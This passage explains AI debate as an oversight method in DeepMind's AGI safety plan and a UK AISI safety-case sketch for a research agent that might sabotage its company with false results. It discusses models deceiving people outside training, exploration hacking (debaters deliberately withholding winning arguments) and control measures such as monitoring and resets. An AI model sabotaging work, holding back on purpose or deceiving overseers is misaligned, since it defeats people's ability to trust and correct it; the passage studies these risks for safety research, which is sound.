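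DeepMind researchers accept that oversight should account for reasons a model can't express, but debate gives them no direct way to do this. One alternative they discuss is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers accept that human feedback is flawed and try to train the model to learn what people meant instead of copying their mistakes. They say researchers don't yet understand generalisation well enough to guarantee this, which is one reason they preferred to work on debate.

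### Debate in DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train a model to pursue the intended goals, which begins with good oversight. Ideally, feedback would be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate is the paper's standard example of how to approach this ideal. If a model gives an answer that isn't the best it knows, its opponent can point this out and win. The researchers planned to concentrate on debate more than on any other method of oversight, because they could study its theory before superhuman systems existed and language models had made experiments possible.

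The paper describes two sources of misalignment, and debate addresses only the first, which is a training signal that rewards the wrong thing. The second is a model that learns the wrong goal from a correct signal because that goal also fits every training example. Such a model could answer honestly throughout training and still deceive people in a situation that training never covered. DeepMind's plan therefore includes searching for unusual situations to train on. It also includes a second line of defence in case training fails, which is to monitor the model and restrict what it can access.

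The researchers were cautious about using the training process as proof of safety, and listed arguments from training incentives among the more speculative options for future systems. The more concrete options in 2025 were to show that a model lacked the ability to cause serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it.

### A safety case with debate at its centre

UK AISI worked out what an argument from training incentives would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report. Staff then reset the data centre before the next question. The argument makes four claims:

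1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Training continues while the company uses the agent, so the error rate stays low.
4. The agent can't do serious damage with so few errors.

Each claim depends on a premise that is currently missing or unproven. Claim 1 requires evidence that the debaters haven't deliberately avoided making winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them (exploration hacking). One suggestion is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Claim 2 requires a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments, stable arguments for most questions, and people who rarely make systematic mistakes on small questions. Claim 3 requires the company to run a debate on every action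 the agent takes and to retrain the agent often.

Claim 4 depends on how much harm a single decision can do. If L is the greatest damage from any one decision, k the number of decisions between training updates, T the total number of decisions and ε the error rate after training, the total damage grows no faster than

L·k·√T + L·ε·T,

up to a constant factor. The first term covers the cost of adapting to new situations and becomes less important per decision over time. The second does not, because a fixed share of the answers remains wrong for as long as the company uses the agent.

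Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions on a question and gets 0.2% of them wrong, which is ten errors. UK AISI assume the worst, that the agent picks its errors as a saboteur would, so the company is safe only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions. A version of the model also debates the finished report several times, and the company uses the report only if it passes every time.

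Honesty is defined here as correctness, so an agent that tells ten deliberate lies counts as no less honest than one that makes ten innocent mistakes. The safety argument doesn't need to distinguish between them, since it has to hold in either case. UK AISI think a proven low error rate would be a reason to expect that the model has broadly good intentions, but they are far from confident about it. They also point out that a report could contain only true statements and still mislead, and they list how far honest answers lead to aligned behaviour as an open problem.

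They judge that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. It also doesn't extend to more dangerous uses, where a single lie could cause serious harm before the model could be retrained.
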